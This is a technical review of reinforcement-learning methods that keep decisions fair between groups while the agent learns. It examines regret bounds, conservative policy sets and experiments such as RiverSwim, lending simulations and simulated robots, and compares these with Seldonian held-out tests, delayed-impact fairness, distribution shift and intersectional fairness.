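The main term grows with √K, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero, but this can take a very long time. With the RiverSwim settings and the constants included, the bound on estimation error is about 7.6 million times √K. Regret can never exceed 10 per episode, and the bound improves on this trivial limit only after more than half a trillion episodes. The actual loss may be much smaller, but the theorem gives no useful estimate of profits at any realistic scale.

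### Several tasks cannot all have low regret

Song and colleagues state a regret bound for each task separately, with a main term of the order of

(|Z|H³/η)√(|S|³|A|K).

They count one person from every group in each episode, whereas Satija and colleagues count one person per episode. With one person per episode and the published bonuses, Song and colleagues' narrower bounds would reduce the factor √(|Z|³) to √|Z|.

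However, the bound cannot hold for every task. The agent maximises the total return over all tasks, but the proof assumes that its policy is also the best for each task. Suppose there are two tasks and each episode has one decision. One action earns 1 on the first task and 0 on the second, and the other action does the reverse. Both groups respond the same way, so treating them alike is perfectly fair.

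Every policy then earns a total of 1 per person. The best policy for either task alone also earns 1, so the two regrets, each measured against the best policy for its task, add up to K in each group. At least one of them is therefore K/2 or more, whatever the agent does.

Song and colleagues instead compare the agent with a policy that maximizes total return, such as always taking the first action. The exploration bonus makes the agent take both actions about equally often, so its regret on the first task is still about K/2 per group. This regret grows with K rather than √K, even though the agent's total return is as high as possible.

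The argument does work for the total over tasks. If the agent uses one mixing weight for all groups and tasks, the number of tasks cancels out of the bonus, because every task has the same uncertainty about transitions. For two groups, the bonus in Song and colleagues' algorithm is exactly large enough, and their main term then bounds the average regret per task. For more groups, the part of the bonus that depends on the margin must again be |Z|/2 times as large.

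Song and colleagues are also inconsistent about the factors of M, the number of tasks. In one lemma, the margin-dependent part of the bonus has a factor of M² that appears in neither the algorithm nor the proof. In another, the bound on waiting time contains M⁴ where the proof gives M.

An agent that must do well on every task would need a different objective, such as maximising its worst result. The fairness conditions do not ensure good results on every task, since they allow both groups to do equally badly on one.

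### The price of allowing no violations

In 2020, Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta analysed several algorithms that may break the constraint while learning. One of them, OptCMDP, chooses an optimistic model together with its policy. Liu and colleagues give its regret as

H²√(|S|³|A|K),

with total violations of the same order. Satija and colleagues cite a slightly better bound, with |S|² in place of |S|³. Going by the figures of Liu and colleagues, ruling out violations multiplies the main term by H/η. With ten steps and a margin of 1, the bound is ten times as high, and the agent needs a hundred times as many episodes to guarantee the same average loss.

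Zheng and Ratliff had already avoided violations in 2020, but their agent knew the transition probabilities and its regret bound grew with the total number of steps to the power of 3/4. Later algorithms cope with unknown transitions and have better bounds. In 2022, Bura and colleagues published DOPE, short for "doubly optimistic and pessimistic exploration", which also starts from a known safe policy. Kitamura and colleagues list it among the algorithms whose regret grows with √K/η. They give the bound that Yu and colleagues reached in 2024 as

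(1/η)√(H⁵|S|²|A|K).

This improves on the main term in Liu and colleagues' bound by a factor of √(H|S|), which is about eight for RiverSwim's ten steps and seven states. That almost cancels the extra factor of ten. But a sharper analysis might also improve the bounds for algorithms that permit violations, so this doesn't show that caution now barely hurts performance.

In their own 2025 work on linear models with d features, Kitamura and colleagues reach a main term of

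(1/η)√(d⁵H⁸K).

An earlier algorithm by Ghosh and colleagues permits violations and has a regret bound of √(d³H⁴K), which does not include the margin. Its computing time grows as Kᴴ, which is about 10⁴³ for 20,000 episodes of ten steps, so the algorithm is unusable in practice. The algorithm of Kitamura and colleagues has a much higher regret bound, but its computing time is manageable and, on the good event, it never violates the constraint.

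Some dependence on the margin is unavoidable. The lower bound that Kitamura and colleagues cite comes from Pacchiano and colleagues and concerns problems with one decision per episode. It states that any algorithm that always stays safe can suffer regret of at least the order of

max{√(|A|K), 1/η²}.

The term 1/η² appears because safe and unsafe policies are hard to tell apart when the margin is small. An agent needs about 1/η² observations to measure a return to within η, and it can't move far from its starting policy until it has them.

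Pacchiano and colleagues did not study groups, but a simple case connects their problem to group fairness. Suppose members of group B always receive a return of zero, and the agent knows this. The fairness condition then limits group A's return to at most ε, which is a constraint on a single cost. An algorithm for group fairness must handle this case too, so it cannot avoid the 1/η² term in general.

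All the zero-violation algorithms that Kitamura and colleagues list have regret of order √K/η, where η is the margin, but the √K term in the lower bound does not depend on the margin. Nobody has yet found an algorithm that removes the factor of 1/η from the main term or proved that it must remain. For a bank that lends for a long time with a margin of 0.01, removing it could make the guaranteed limit on its loss a hundred times smaller.

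## What happened when the methods were tried?

The regret bound improves on the trivial limit only after half a trillion episodes, so we need experiments to tell whether the method is useful in practice. Liu and colleagues had published no experiments for unknown transitions. Satija and colleagues tested the method on RiverSwim and the lending model, then built approximate versions for problems too large to store counts in a table.

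### Two groups of swimmers

In their RiverSwim, swimmers earn 0.01 at the first of the seven positions, 0.1 halfway and 1 at the far end. One group moves erratically and almost always starts at the first position, while the other moves more steadily and almost always starts at the second. Without a fairness condition, the best policy keeps the erratic group near the halfway point, for a return of 0.42, and takes the steady group to the far end, for a return of 3.19.

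The gap of 2.77 between the two groups' returns far exceeds the threshold of 1.1. The erratic group's return cannot exceed 0.42, so a fair policy must limit the steady group's return to 1.52. This cuts the two groups' combined return by 46 per cent, so RiverSwim is a severe test of whether an agent will stay within the threshold when exceeding it would bring a higher return.

Each episode included one swimmer from each group. To make exploration difficult, Satija and colleagues chose a starting policy that easily reaches the halfway point but hardly ever reaches the far end. They compared their agent with a baseline that begins with the same policy, then treats its estimated transition model as exact and solves the linear program for the best fair policy.

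| Over 20,000 episodes | Cautious agent | Baseline that trusts its estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair episodes | 3 | about 2,500 |
| Share of episodes | 0.015% | 12.5% |
| When they happened | on first leaving the starting policy | after discovering the far end |
| Regret | slowing, but still rising at the end | rises steadily for most of the run, then levels off |

The cautious agent left its starting policy after about 200 episodes and earned more than that policy from then on. It soon came close to the threshold and then improved more slowly because it had little room to try anything else. The baseline did worse than the starting policy at first, apparently because poor estimates kept it at the first position.

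Satija and colleagues compare the share of unfair episodes with δ, which they set at 0.1, and conclude that their agent met its target. But δ is the allowed failure rate for whole runs, not episodes, so a run with three unfair episodes is a failure. One failed run is compatible with a 10 per cent failure rate, and checking that rate would require many runs.

### A radius 3,000 times too small

The theorem could not have explained a success either, because the agent did not use the radius the theorem requires. Satija and colleagues multiplied that radius by 0.0003 in RiverSwim and by 0.0005 in the lending simulation. With the full radius, as calculated earlier, no policy could have qualified in RiverSwim before about 14 million episodes. They say they scaled the radius down to save computing time, and the scaling factor is the only setting they tuned.

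The scaled radius is much smaller than the typical error in an estimated probability, so we would expect unfairness when the agent first relied on its own estimates. The three unfair episodes occurred at that point.

There were only three because the agent multiplies the radius by 141 before adjusting the rewards, and that factor is extremely generous. After N visits to a state and action, the scaled allowance is about 0.2/√N. Suppose an action leads to one of two equally likely states, and one is worth 0.4 more than the other. The typical error in the action's estimated value is also 0.2/√N, so the scaled method leaves a margin of about one standard error here. The margins add up over the ten steps, while the errors partly cancel.

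The agent in the experiment therefore behaved as if it added a moderate statistical margin to its estimated gap. The result suggests that this sensible heuristic can prevent most violations in a small problem with a margin of this size, but nobody has proved which scale is safe. Satija and colleagues found a suitable range, from 0.0001 to 0.001, by trying values in the simulator. A bank that searched this way for a scale would treat real applicants unfairly whenever it tried one that was too small.

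The scale also affects exploration. A run with a factor of 0.0001 showed similar trends but needed more data, although we might expect a smaller radius to speed up learning. It probably learned more slowly because the same factor shrinks the exploration bonus. For an untried action, the bonus is about 16 with a factor of 0.0003 and about 5 with 0.0001. Separate factors for the fairness conditions and the bonus would let a user adjust caution without weakening exploration.

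The baseline has neither a margin for error nor an exploration bonus, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. The bonus probably explains why the cautious agent found the far end early, and the margin probably explains why it rarely broke the threshold afterwards. A more informative baseline would keep the bonus and simply require an estimated gap of, say, 0.9 instead of 1.1. If that did equally well, the elaborate confidence bounds would have added little in practice.

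### The lending simulation

In the lending simulation, each person applies five times, a rejection has a 0.7 probability of lowering the score of someone in group low, and the threshold is 0.11 loans. The most profitable policy earns the bank 13.64, and the best fair policy earns 13.58. Fairness reduces the bank's return by only 0.4 per cent, whereas it reduces the combined return in RiverSwim by 46 per cent. Wen and colleagues had also found only a small reduction in their loan model.

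Satija and colleagues report a gap of 50 approved loans under the most profitable policy and 10 under the fair one, but do not say how many people the counts cover. They cannot be gaps per person, because nobody can receive more than five loans. If they are totals for 100 people from each group, the gaps are 0.5 and 0.1 loans per person, and the gap of 0.1 fits the threshold. The bank's returns are also on a different scale from those in the theory, which assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and would therefore limit the total for five applications to 5.

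Satija and colleagues ran the simulation with equal groups, with 90% of applicants from one group, and with 90% from the other. In all three cases, their agent committed close to zero fairness violations, and its regret grew more slowly than the number of episodes. The baseline again committed many violations, but this time its regret was very low.

Lending probably favours the baseline because the agent doesn't have to discover a distant reward. Our regret measure also favours the baseline, because an agent that ends up with the most profitable unfair policy earns 0.06 more per episode than it would with the best fair one. Low regret therefore indicates success only if the agent also stays fair.

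### Fair on one task, unfair on another

In the two-task RiverSwim of Song and colleagues, described earlier, an agent trained to be fair on the first task, reaching the far end, was unfair on the second, swimming past the third position. This can happen if both groups rarely reach the far end, because their returns on the first task are then nearly equal even if one group passes the third position much more often than the other.

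Their multi-task agent avoided significant violations on both tasks and still earned a high return on the first. They present these results only as graphs and don't state the threshold, the number of episodes or whether they scaled the radius. Their bounds are narrower than those of Satija and colleagues, but with the same settings, each combination would still need about 33 million visits before any policy could qualify, so they probably scaled the radius too.

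The experiment is the closest thing to a replication of the original method. A different research group ran the single-task algorithm on a similar problem, where it kept the gap on its own task about as small as the new algorithm did.

### Small steps instead of a certified set

A robot's joint angles and speeds can take infinitely many values, so an agent cannot list every state in a linear program or count its visits to each one. For such problems, Satija and colleagues train a separate neural network to choose actions for each group, improving the networks in small steps. They also switch from fixed-length episodes to a discounted return, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1.

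Each step updates one group's policy and leaves the others alone. The agent has data only from the old policy, so it has to predict what the new one will do. It uses the advantage A(s, a), which is how much better action a is in state s than the old policy's average action there. The predicted change in the group's return is

E[A(s, a)] / (1 − γ),

where the states come from the old policy and the actions from the new one. The fairness condition is that the current difference between the two groups, plus this predicted change, must lie between −ε and ε.

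The prediction ignores that a new policy also leads to new states. It is accurate only if the policy changes little, so the method confines each update to a trust region. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policies, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, may be at most κ. The gap can then exceed ε by at most

√(2κ) γξ / (1 − γ)²,

where ξ is the largest average advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy's actions have in any state. This comes from an earlier method called Constrained Policy Optimization.

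The bound is very weak at typical settings. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.01, it is about 1,400 times ξ, so if the new policy's actions were better by one point in some state, the bound would allow a violation of 1,400 points.

The bound also assumes that the agent knows the current gap and the advantages exactly, but the agent estimates them from a batch of recent episodes. It adds no margin for sampling error, although the conservative set relied entirely on such a margin. The large-scale versions therefore have no guarantee that every policy is fair with probability 1 − δ, and no regret bound.

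### Penalties that respond to a measured gap

Solving the trust-region problem exactly takes a lot of computation, so Satija and colleagues use two approximations, both of which modify Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm for training neural networks to choose actions. FOC-PPO first computes the best policy inside the trust region and then moves the network towards it. Lagrangian-PPO adds penalties for unfairness to PPO's usual objective. An approximate version of the bound above holds for FOC-PPO, but whether any such bound holds for Lagrangian-PPO is an open question.

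The two methods adjust their penalties by the same rule. Let G be the measured return of the group being updated minus that of the other group. The penalty weights ν₁ and ν₂ start at zero, and before each update the agent sets

ν₁ ← ν₁ − 0.01(ε − G) and ν₂ ← ν₂ − 0.01(ε + G),

keeping both between 0 and 1,000. In these experiments, the agent's reward is also the measure of fairness, so the update uses (1 − ν₁ + ν₂) times the advantage.

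Suppose the threshold is 1,000 and one group is ahead by 1,100. Its ν₁ rises from 0 to 1, the multiplier falls to zero, and the group stops learning. If the gap is still 1,100 at the next update, the multiplier becomes −1 and the network learns to perform worse. The trailing group's ν₂ also rises, which strengthens its updates but does not change which actions count as good.

While the measured gap is below the threshold, both weights stay at zero and the agent learns as if there were no fairness condition. The penalty begins only after a measured violation, whereas the conservative set requires a policy to pass the test before it is applied to anyone.

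### Runners and a maze

Satija and colleagues tested these algorithms on Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The three groups were the standard runner, one with feet twice as large and one with ten times the friction. With a threshold of 10,000, which no policy could exceed, both fair algorithms did about as well as ordinary PPO. When the threshold was 1,000, PPO exceeded it and both fair algorithms stayed within it, with FOC-PPO getting a slightly higher return than the other. These results are averages over ten runs, smoothed over time, so brief violations in individual runs might not be visible.

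In the maze, an agent loses 0.05 per step and gains 1 for reaching the goal. Small agents can use a narrow opening, while agents five times as large must take a longer route. The threshold of 0.5 allows a difference of about ten steps if both reach the goal.

In the maze, the algorithms had no fair policy to start from. Small agents reach the goal sooner than large ones even when moving at random, so every algorithm began with a gap well above the threshold. The two fair algorithms later reduced the gap to the threshold and kept it there, partly by holding back the small agents until the large ones had learned to reach the goal reliably. The small agents' returns dipped in the meantime. The penalty rule would produce this pattern because it makes the leading group's multiplier negative.

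Satija and colleagues also trained agents with one random seed and tested them in ten environments with other seeds, using the strictest thresholds (500 for the runners and 0.5 for the maze). Both fair algorithms came much closer to the limit than ordinary PPO, but neither satisfied it perfectly, so training within a limit did not ensure fairness even in new instances of the same simulation.

### Six pairs of robots and two tasks

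Song and colleagues extended FOC-PPO's approach to several tasks. With two groups and two tasks, each update has four fairness conditions, two per task, one for each direction of the gap between the groups. They trained simulated robots to run forwards and backwards, with three backward episodes for every forward one.

Their baseline was the single-task method, which they strengthened by alternating its fairness condition between the two tasks. The table gives the larger of the two tasks' fairness violations, with standard errors.

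| Groups | Alternating baseline | Multi-task method | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant and Humanoid | 406 ± 16 | 336 ± 13 | 17% |
| Hopper and Humanoid | 469 ± 33 | 238 ± 30 | 49% |
| Hopper and Half-Cheetah with 1.5 times the gravity | 856 ± 114 | 589 ± 81 | 31% |
| Standard Half-Cheetah and one with 1.5 times the gravity | 310 ± 72 | 219 ± 48 | 29% |
| Standard Half-Cheetah and one with feet twice as large | 392 ± 44 | 166 ± 30 | 58% |
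| Hopper and Half-Cheetah with 30 times the friction | 805 ± 105 | 488 ± 78 | 39% |

The multi-task method did better in all six pairs. The difference is about five standard errors for the Hopper and the Humanoid, but only about one for the standard Half-Cheetah and the one with stronger gravity, so chance could easily explain those two differences.

The table does not show whether the method met its target, because Song and colleagues do not state the threshold for these runs. They also do not say whether a violation means the whole gap or only the part above the threshold. If it means only the part above, the new method was unfair in every pair. If it means the whole gap, the method would still fail for the Hopper and the high-gravity Half-Cheetah at a threshold of 500, the strictest that Satija and colleagues used for their runners.

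Some of the pairs are also odd examples of groups. A Hopper has one leg and three motors, while a Humanoid has 17 motors, so they do not share states and actions as groups in the formal model do. Separate networks still make training possible, but we can learn little about treating people alike from equal scores for such different machines.

### Later tests and real data

Nobody appears to have tested the conservative policy set on real records of loans, admissions or medical treatment. Satija and colleagues described their tests as synthetic and named real applications as the next step. Later work has mostly changed the method or addressed a different question.

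*Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (2025) tests FairFictRL, an algorithm designed to give every group at least a minimum average reward, on a small artificial graph. A learner and a regulator take turns, and the regulator runs each new policy for 500 episodes to measure the groups' rewards. In one run, the required minimum was 0.04 per step. Without this requirement, the best policy moves to a position that rewards one group and stays there, earning at most 0.3 per step. As the required minimum rises, total reward falls and the groups' rewards converge until they are equal. Because the regulator measures each policy by running it, this approach does not certify a policy in advance.

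Penalties have remained popular for larger problems. *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) adds them to PPO for multi-agent systems, using demographic parity or one of two other definitions of fairness. This method balances fairness against reward, whereas a conservative set excludes every policy that cannot be certified as fair.

The closest work with real data concerns language models. In *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning and Large Language Models*, Song (2025) studied reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. He used metadata from the preprint server arXiv to test whether these scores satisfy demographic parity. When he trained a small language model, Phi-1.5, with biased reward models, the bias carried over to it. In *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) built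 a benchmark for group fairness in reward models. Both studies measure unfairness in existing systems but don't test whether an agent can stay fair while it learns.

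## What other guarantees of fairness under uncertainty are on offer?

The conservative policy set guarantees fairness in every episode, but with the full confidence radius an agent may need hundreds of millions of episodes before it can leave its starting policy. Some other methods give the same guarantee but learn more crudely. Others allow unfairness that decreases over time, or certify a single policy instead of a whole set.

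### Explore first, then keep one policy

Wen and colleagues use explore-then-commit. The bank applies one exploration policy for N₀ episodes, estimates the transition probabilities from the resulting data, and then uses a single policy from then on. With probability at least 1 − δ, the scheme is fair in every episode, including the exploration episodes.

The exploration policy must give applicants the same expected reward in every state. Each person's expected reward is then the same at every step, however their score changes, so both groups have the same expected total under any transition probabilities. In lending, this means granting every loan with the same probability, regardless of score.

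The exploration policy in the 2019 version of the paper is fair by construction, so the objection by Satija and colleagues that random exploration can be unfair does not apply to it. But a useful policy of this kind may not exist. In most squares of a maze, every action gives the agent a reward of −0.05. Under a fair policy, which has the same expected reward everywhere, the agent could therefore never step onto the goal and would learn nothing about reaching it.

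The theorem also requires the exploration policy to try every action in every state. Wen and colleagues explore with the most profitable policy that treats all states alike. If that policy grants every loan, the bank never sees the effect of a rejection. To meet the requirement, it would have to accept less profit and decide each application at random.

The number of exploration episodes is

N₀ = 128H²n²R² log(2n²|A|/δ) / (λ₀²ε²),

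where n is the number of combinations of group and score, R is the largest reward, and λ₀ is the smallest share of its time that the exploration policy spends on any combination of group, score and decision. Take the bank with two applications and three scores, two groups of equal size, and ε and δ both at 0.1. If it tosses a coin for every loan, its rarest combinations involve people from group high with a score of 4, and each takes up 1/80 of the time. The formula then asks for 86 billion applicants.

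Starting from the same coin-toss policy, Satija and colleagues' agent could begin using the conservative set after about 220 million, which is roughly 400 times fewer but still far too many. Their allowance for error gives little weight to combinations that a policy rarely reaches, whereas N₀ grows with the inverse square of the share of the rarest combination.

After exploring, the bank picks the most profitable policy whose estimated gap is at most ε/2. If every policy's estimated gap is now within ε/4 of its true gap, the chosen policy's true gap is at most 3ε/4, which is within the threshold. But a policy with a true gap of 0.9ε would fail the test, so the bank cannot promise to match its profit. Only policies with a true gap of at most ε/4 are certain to pass, so Wen and colleagues measure regret against the best of those.

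This can be a much weaker standard. In RiverSwim, the best policy within the threshold of 1.1 earns the two groups a combined return of 1.94. If the threshold is cut to a quarter of that, the steady group can be at most 0.275 ahead of the erratic one, and the best combined return falls to about 1.12. An agent could therefore have no regret by this measure and still earn 42 per cent less than the best fair policy.

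The theorem also uses ε for both the fairness threshold and the reward that the bank may lose in each later episode. With ε fixed at 0.1, the bank could lose 0.1 in every later episode. Wen and colleagues get a regret of order N^(2/3) over N episodes by letting ε shrink as N grows. They state the rate as N^(−2/3), apparently by mistake, since exploration would then take longer than the N episodes available. The rate N^(−1/3) does give their result, but the fairness threshold then depends on the number of episodes, so a bank that plans for a million applicants would need a threshold of 0.01.

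The bank always has at least one fair policy after exploring, because the exploration policy also has a gap of zero in the estimated model. The method cannot start if no suitable exploration policy exists.

Wen and colleagues also use the same exploration policy when the bank knows the transitions but not the distribution of starting scores. The bank applies the policy until the scores settle into a stable distribution that it can calculate, and then plans from there. Their guarantee compares the result only with what was achievable from that point on, so it does not cover any loss from the exploration policy pushing people into worse scores before then.

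### Unfairness that fades with time

Deng and colleagues require the bank to approve the same share of each group at every step, within a tolerance for estimation error. Their guarantee applies after an initial number of episodes that grows with the cube of the horizon. After that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between the groups' approval rates in episode k, averaged over steps, is at most on the order of k^(−1/3). Halving this bound takes eight times as many episodes, and the total unfairness it permits over K episodes grows roughly as K^(2/3).

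The slow rate comes from forced exploration. In episode k, the bank must approve every applicant with probability at least k^(−1/3), whatever their score. If every state occurs with at least some fixed probability, the number of approvals observed in each state grows at least as fast as k^(2/3). Errors in estimated probabilities shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations, which gives the k^(−1/3) rate.

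Deng and colleagues assume that every decision in every state can lead to every next state with at least some fixed positive probability, which ensures that every state appears. A credit score that moves one point at a time violates this assumption, because it cannot jump from 4 to 6. The assumption also ensures that a fair policy exists, so the method does not cover cases where none does.

They tested the method on a simulation with invented transitions and starting scores from real FICO credit data for Black and non-Hispanic White Americans. At a given level of reward, the method was less unfair than an agent that was only penalized for unfairness. However, the published allowance is too large to explain this result if each episode had one applicant per group. A difference between two approval rates can't exceed 1, so the condition excludes nothing until the allowance drops below 1. With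 their eight steps, ten states, δ of 0.1 and up to 262,144 episodes, that takes about 266,000 visits to the rarest combination of state and decision. One applicant per group in each episode would supply only about 105,000 visits to the average combination, so the experiment must have used more applicants or a smaller allowance.

*Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics* (Yin, Raab and colleagues, 2023) treats the joint distribution of features, qualifications and groups as the state, and the choice of a classifier as the action. Tables of counts are no use when the state is a whole population, but defining the state this way allows goals that concern the population itself, such as equal shares of qualified people in both groups.

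L-UCBFair estimates future reward and future fairness from a list of d features and adds a bonus for uncertainty to both estimates. It maximises reward plus a weight times fairness. The weight rises after episodes in which the estimated fairness is too low and falls after other episodes. With high probability, both the regret and the total fairness violation over K episodes are at most of the order of H²√(d³K).

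As in Liu and colleagues' method for a single cost, episodes that are fairer than required offset violations in others. However, because the disparity is never negative, favouring one group in one episode does not cancel out favouring the other group in the next.

Yin and colleagues argue that an agent learning in the real world cannot unconditionally guarantee fairness over a finite number of steps. Satija and colleagues can still guarantee it with high probability because they start from a known policy. Yin and colleagues' algorithm, L-UCBFair, needs no such policy. It assumes that some policy is fair by a margin, that the optimal weight stays below a known limit, and that transitions and rewards are linear in the features. For their experiments, they trained a neural network in advance to find features that roughly satisfy the linearity assumption.

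The theorem requires a great deal of computation. The algorithm divides the possible classifiers into regions and evaluates each region at every step, and the regions must get smaller as the number of episodes grows. With two approval thresholds, 2,000 episodes of 150 steps, and the other constants in the formula set to about 1, there are some 700 billion regions, so any practical version has to use a much coarser division.

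The simulations show why long-term effects can matter. Yin and colleagues modelled two groups whose qualification rates respond to the classifier, partly using census data on income. In one setting, a classifier that optimised immediate accuracy, with a penalty for unequal approval rates, became less fair over time. L-UCBFair gave up some accuracy at first to move both groups towards high qualification rates, after which it could be both accurate and fair. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that only deployment on real people could validate this, and that such a trial would raise practical and ethical problems.

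### Testing one candidate on held-out data

A bank with good records may not need to experiment on new applicants. Seldonian algorithms, a class that Thomas and colleagues defined in 2019, take past data and return a model that violates a chosen constraint with probability at most δ. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) describes them as splitting the data in two, using one part to choose a candidate model and the other to calculate an upper bound on how badly that candidate violates the constraint. If the bound is too high, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

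The data is split because a candidate policy may look fair by chance on the data used to choose it. The held-out data played no part in the choice, so an ordinary confidence bound for a single policy is enough. The conservative set needs bounds that hold for every policy at once, which is a much stronger requirement.

RobinHood, which Metevier and colleagues published in 2019, applies this idea to problems with one decision per person. The user writes the fairness condition as a formula, such as the difference between two groups' average outcomes minus ε, and the algorithm calculates confidence intervals for the formula's parts and combines them. It widens these intervals while searching for a candidate, because it would otherwise keep picking candidates that barely pass on the first part of the data and fail on the second.

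The records come from an old policy, so the algorithm has to reweight them. Each person's weight is the probability that the new policy would make the decision they received, divided by the probability that the old policy would. If the bank used to toss a coin and now wants to grant every loan, people who received a loan get a weight of 2 and people who were rejected get a weight of 0. In the earlier example, 80 per cent of borrowers in group A and 70 per cent in group B end up in good standing. With a threshold of 0.15 and δ at 0.05, the bank needs about 14,000 held-out records from each group to certify the new policy using Hoeffding's inequality.

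For repeated decisions, the weights multiply. Only one person in 1,024 received ten loans in a row under the coin toss, so that person would have to count 1,024 times. With Hoeffding's inequality, a weight that large raises the number of records needed by a factor of about a million. An estimated transition model avoids this growth because it can combine single steps from different people's records. It is therefore better suited than a held-out test to long episodes, but less suited to single decisions.

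An empty policy set means that no policy can pass given the current bounds, whereas "No Solution Found" means only that one candidate failed, and another might have passed. But the bank can't keep trying candidates on the same held-out data. If twenty unfair candidates each have a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 100 per cent. To try twenty safely, the bank would have to divide δ by twenty, whereas it can search the conservative set as often as it likes without changing δ.

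The bank cannot tell from either answer whether it has too little data or wants something impossible. It also doesn't learn what to do next, except that the learning agent of Satija and colleagues can run its starting policy and collect new data that way. After "No Solution Found", Metevier and colleagues leave the decision to the user, who may fall back on a policy known to be fair or deploy nothing. The formal guarantee counts "No Solution Found" as fair, so it holds even if the bank responds by keeping its old, unfair policy.

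*Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) criticises RobinHood as overly conservative and reliant on a black-box search that is hard to apply to large datasets. In the paper's example, a real task of sending people reminders to collect their prescriptions, ordinary optimisation widened the gap between two groups. However, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* uses the Seldonian test on a larger kind of model, a language model trained on human judgements, to limit unsafe answers rather than unfairness between groups.

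*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) raises a different limitation of Seldonian algorithms. They can certify the models they return, but they cannot regulate a model trained by someone else. A bank could run a held-out test on a scoring model it bought, but if the model failed, the test would provide no way to adjust it.

### Effects that appear years later

*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) extends the held-out test to consequences that take time to appear. Its algorithm, ELF, needs records of what happened to people after past decisions, such as their savings rate two years after a loan application, but not a model of how loans affect savings.

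The constraint sets a minimum for a group's average outcome. For example, the bank could require that average savings in a disadvantaged group not fall below their level under the old model. If the old model approved an applicant with probability 0.5 and the new one would approve her with probability 0.9, ELF weights her later savings by 1.8 if she got the loan and by 0.2 if she did not. ELF then calculates an upper confidence bound on the shortfall, using either Hoeffding's inequality or Student's t-test. The t-test needs less data but is exact only if the sum of the weighted outcomes is normally distributed.

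Weber and colleagues prove that ELF returns an unfair model with probability at most δ. An algorithm that always returned "No Solution Found" would also meet this guarantee, so they prove a second one: under mild assumptions, if a fair model exists, the probability that ELF finds one approaches 1 as the amount of data grows.

Both results assume that a decision has the same later effect whichever model made it. This is reasonable for a single loan followed by two years of saving, but it fails if the outcome is the total number of loans over those two years, because the new model will also decide the later applications. In the example of the bank with two applications, how much a rejection harms someone depends on how the bank treats them when they return with a lower score. ELF therefore cannot replace the transition model in the problem that Satija and colleagues address.

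Waiting for delayed effects also makes the data old. Weber and colleagues point out that their guarantee requires that the world not change, and that this assumption is harder to defend the longer the bank has to wait for results.

### When the population changes

*A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) describes a method by Giguere and colleagues for populations whose demographic make-up will shift predictably. The user supplies the future proportions, or a range for each. The algorithm then tests a candidate model on held-out data, using a bound calculated for the future population, and returns no model if the candidate fails.

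Suppose 80 per cent of borrowers in group A stay in good standing. In group B, 60 per cent of younger borrowers and 80 per cent of older ones do, and half of the group is young, so its average is 70 per cent. If the bank expects the young share to lie between 50 and 80 per cent, it must allow for an average as low as 64 per cent. The gap could then be 0.16, which exceeds a threshold of 0.15 even though today's gap is 0.10. A change in the relative sizes of groups A and B would not affect the gap, because it compares the groups' averages.

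For less predictable changes, *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) calculates how much a fairness violation can grow if the population changes by at most a given amount. Its example is a classifier trained on 2014 data from US states, which could become less accurate and less fair when applied to 2018 data.

The choice of fairness measure affects how well a guarantee holds when the population changes. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) considers a change in the share of qualified people within each group, while the features the classifier sees keep the same distribution among each group's qualified members and among its unqualified members. The paper proves that equalized odds then carries over exactly, whereas demographic parity can fail even if the classifier stays the same. Suppose a bank approves 90 per cent of people who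 would repay and 20 per cent of those who would not, in both groups. If 80 per cent of each group would repay, the bank approves 76 per cent of each group. If that share falls to 60 per cent in group B, the bank approves only 62 per cent of group B, 14 percentage points less than in the other group.

Satija and colleagues mainly use demographic parity, so this kind of change can break their guarantee. But if only the distribution of starting scores changes, and people with a given score still behave as before, the old transition estimates remain valid. The bank can then put the new starting distribution into the linear program and calculate a new conservative set. If the transitions themselves change, it has to collect new data.

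### A million overlapping groups

All of these methods become harder to use as the number of groups grows. Treating women and men alike, and Black and White applicants alike, does not ensure that Black women do as well as everyone else. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics produce 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations, and comparing every pair would require more than a trillion fairness conditions in the linear program.

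*Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* requires each group's total reward to be at least α, so it needs one condition per group instead of two per pair of groups. A learner and a regulator take turns. The regulator finds the group furthest below α and adds a weight of up to C to that group's reward, and the learner then finds the best policy for the new reward. The paper assumes that a solver is available for the problem of finding this group, so the regulator need not check the groups one by one.

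The paper has three results. For small problems, the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, but with the sixth power of the number of states. For large state spaces, the paper proves a similar result that does not depend on the number of states, provided a short list of test cases can tell any two groups apart. Groups defined by combinations of characteristics meet this condition. Going from 20 characteristics to 40 multiplies the number of groups by about a million but the number of rounds by only about 5.7. For arbitrary groups, the paper's FairFictRL algorithm eventually reaches the right answer, but the paper gives no useful limit on how long this takes. The experiments used FairFictRL with just three groups that did not overlap, so they hardly tested the paper's main contribution, which is handling many overlapping groups.

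The guarantee applies to a random mixture of policies that the algorithm returns. Suppose α is 1, one policy gives group A a reward of 2 and group B nothing, and another does the reverse. Choosing between them by coin toss gives both groups 1 on average, even though each policy leaves one group with nothing. The paper proposes to stop surpluses from cancelling shortfalls by penalising shortfalls without rewarding surpluses. However, it still calculates the shortfall from the mixture's average reward, so the shortfall in this example is zero, and its appendix notes that the same mixtures remain allowed. To exclude the coin toss, the algorithm would have to calculate the shortfall for each policy before averaging, but the learner's task would then no longer be an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a single reward.

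A common minimum also needs care when groups differ in size, because the reward is a group's total rather than its average per member. If one applicant in a thousand has a certain combination of attributes, that group can receive at most a thousandth of all loans, however generously the bank treats it. The paper allows a separate minimum for each group, which would have to reflect the group's size when the groups consist of people.

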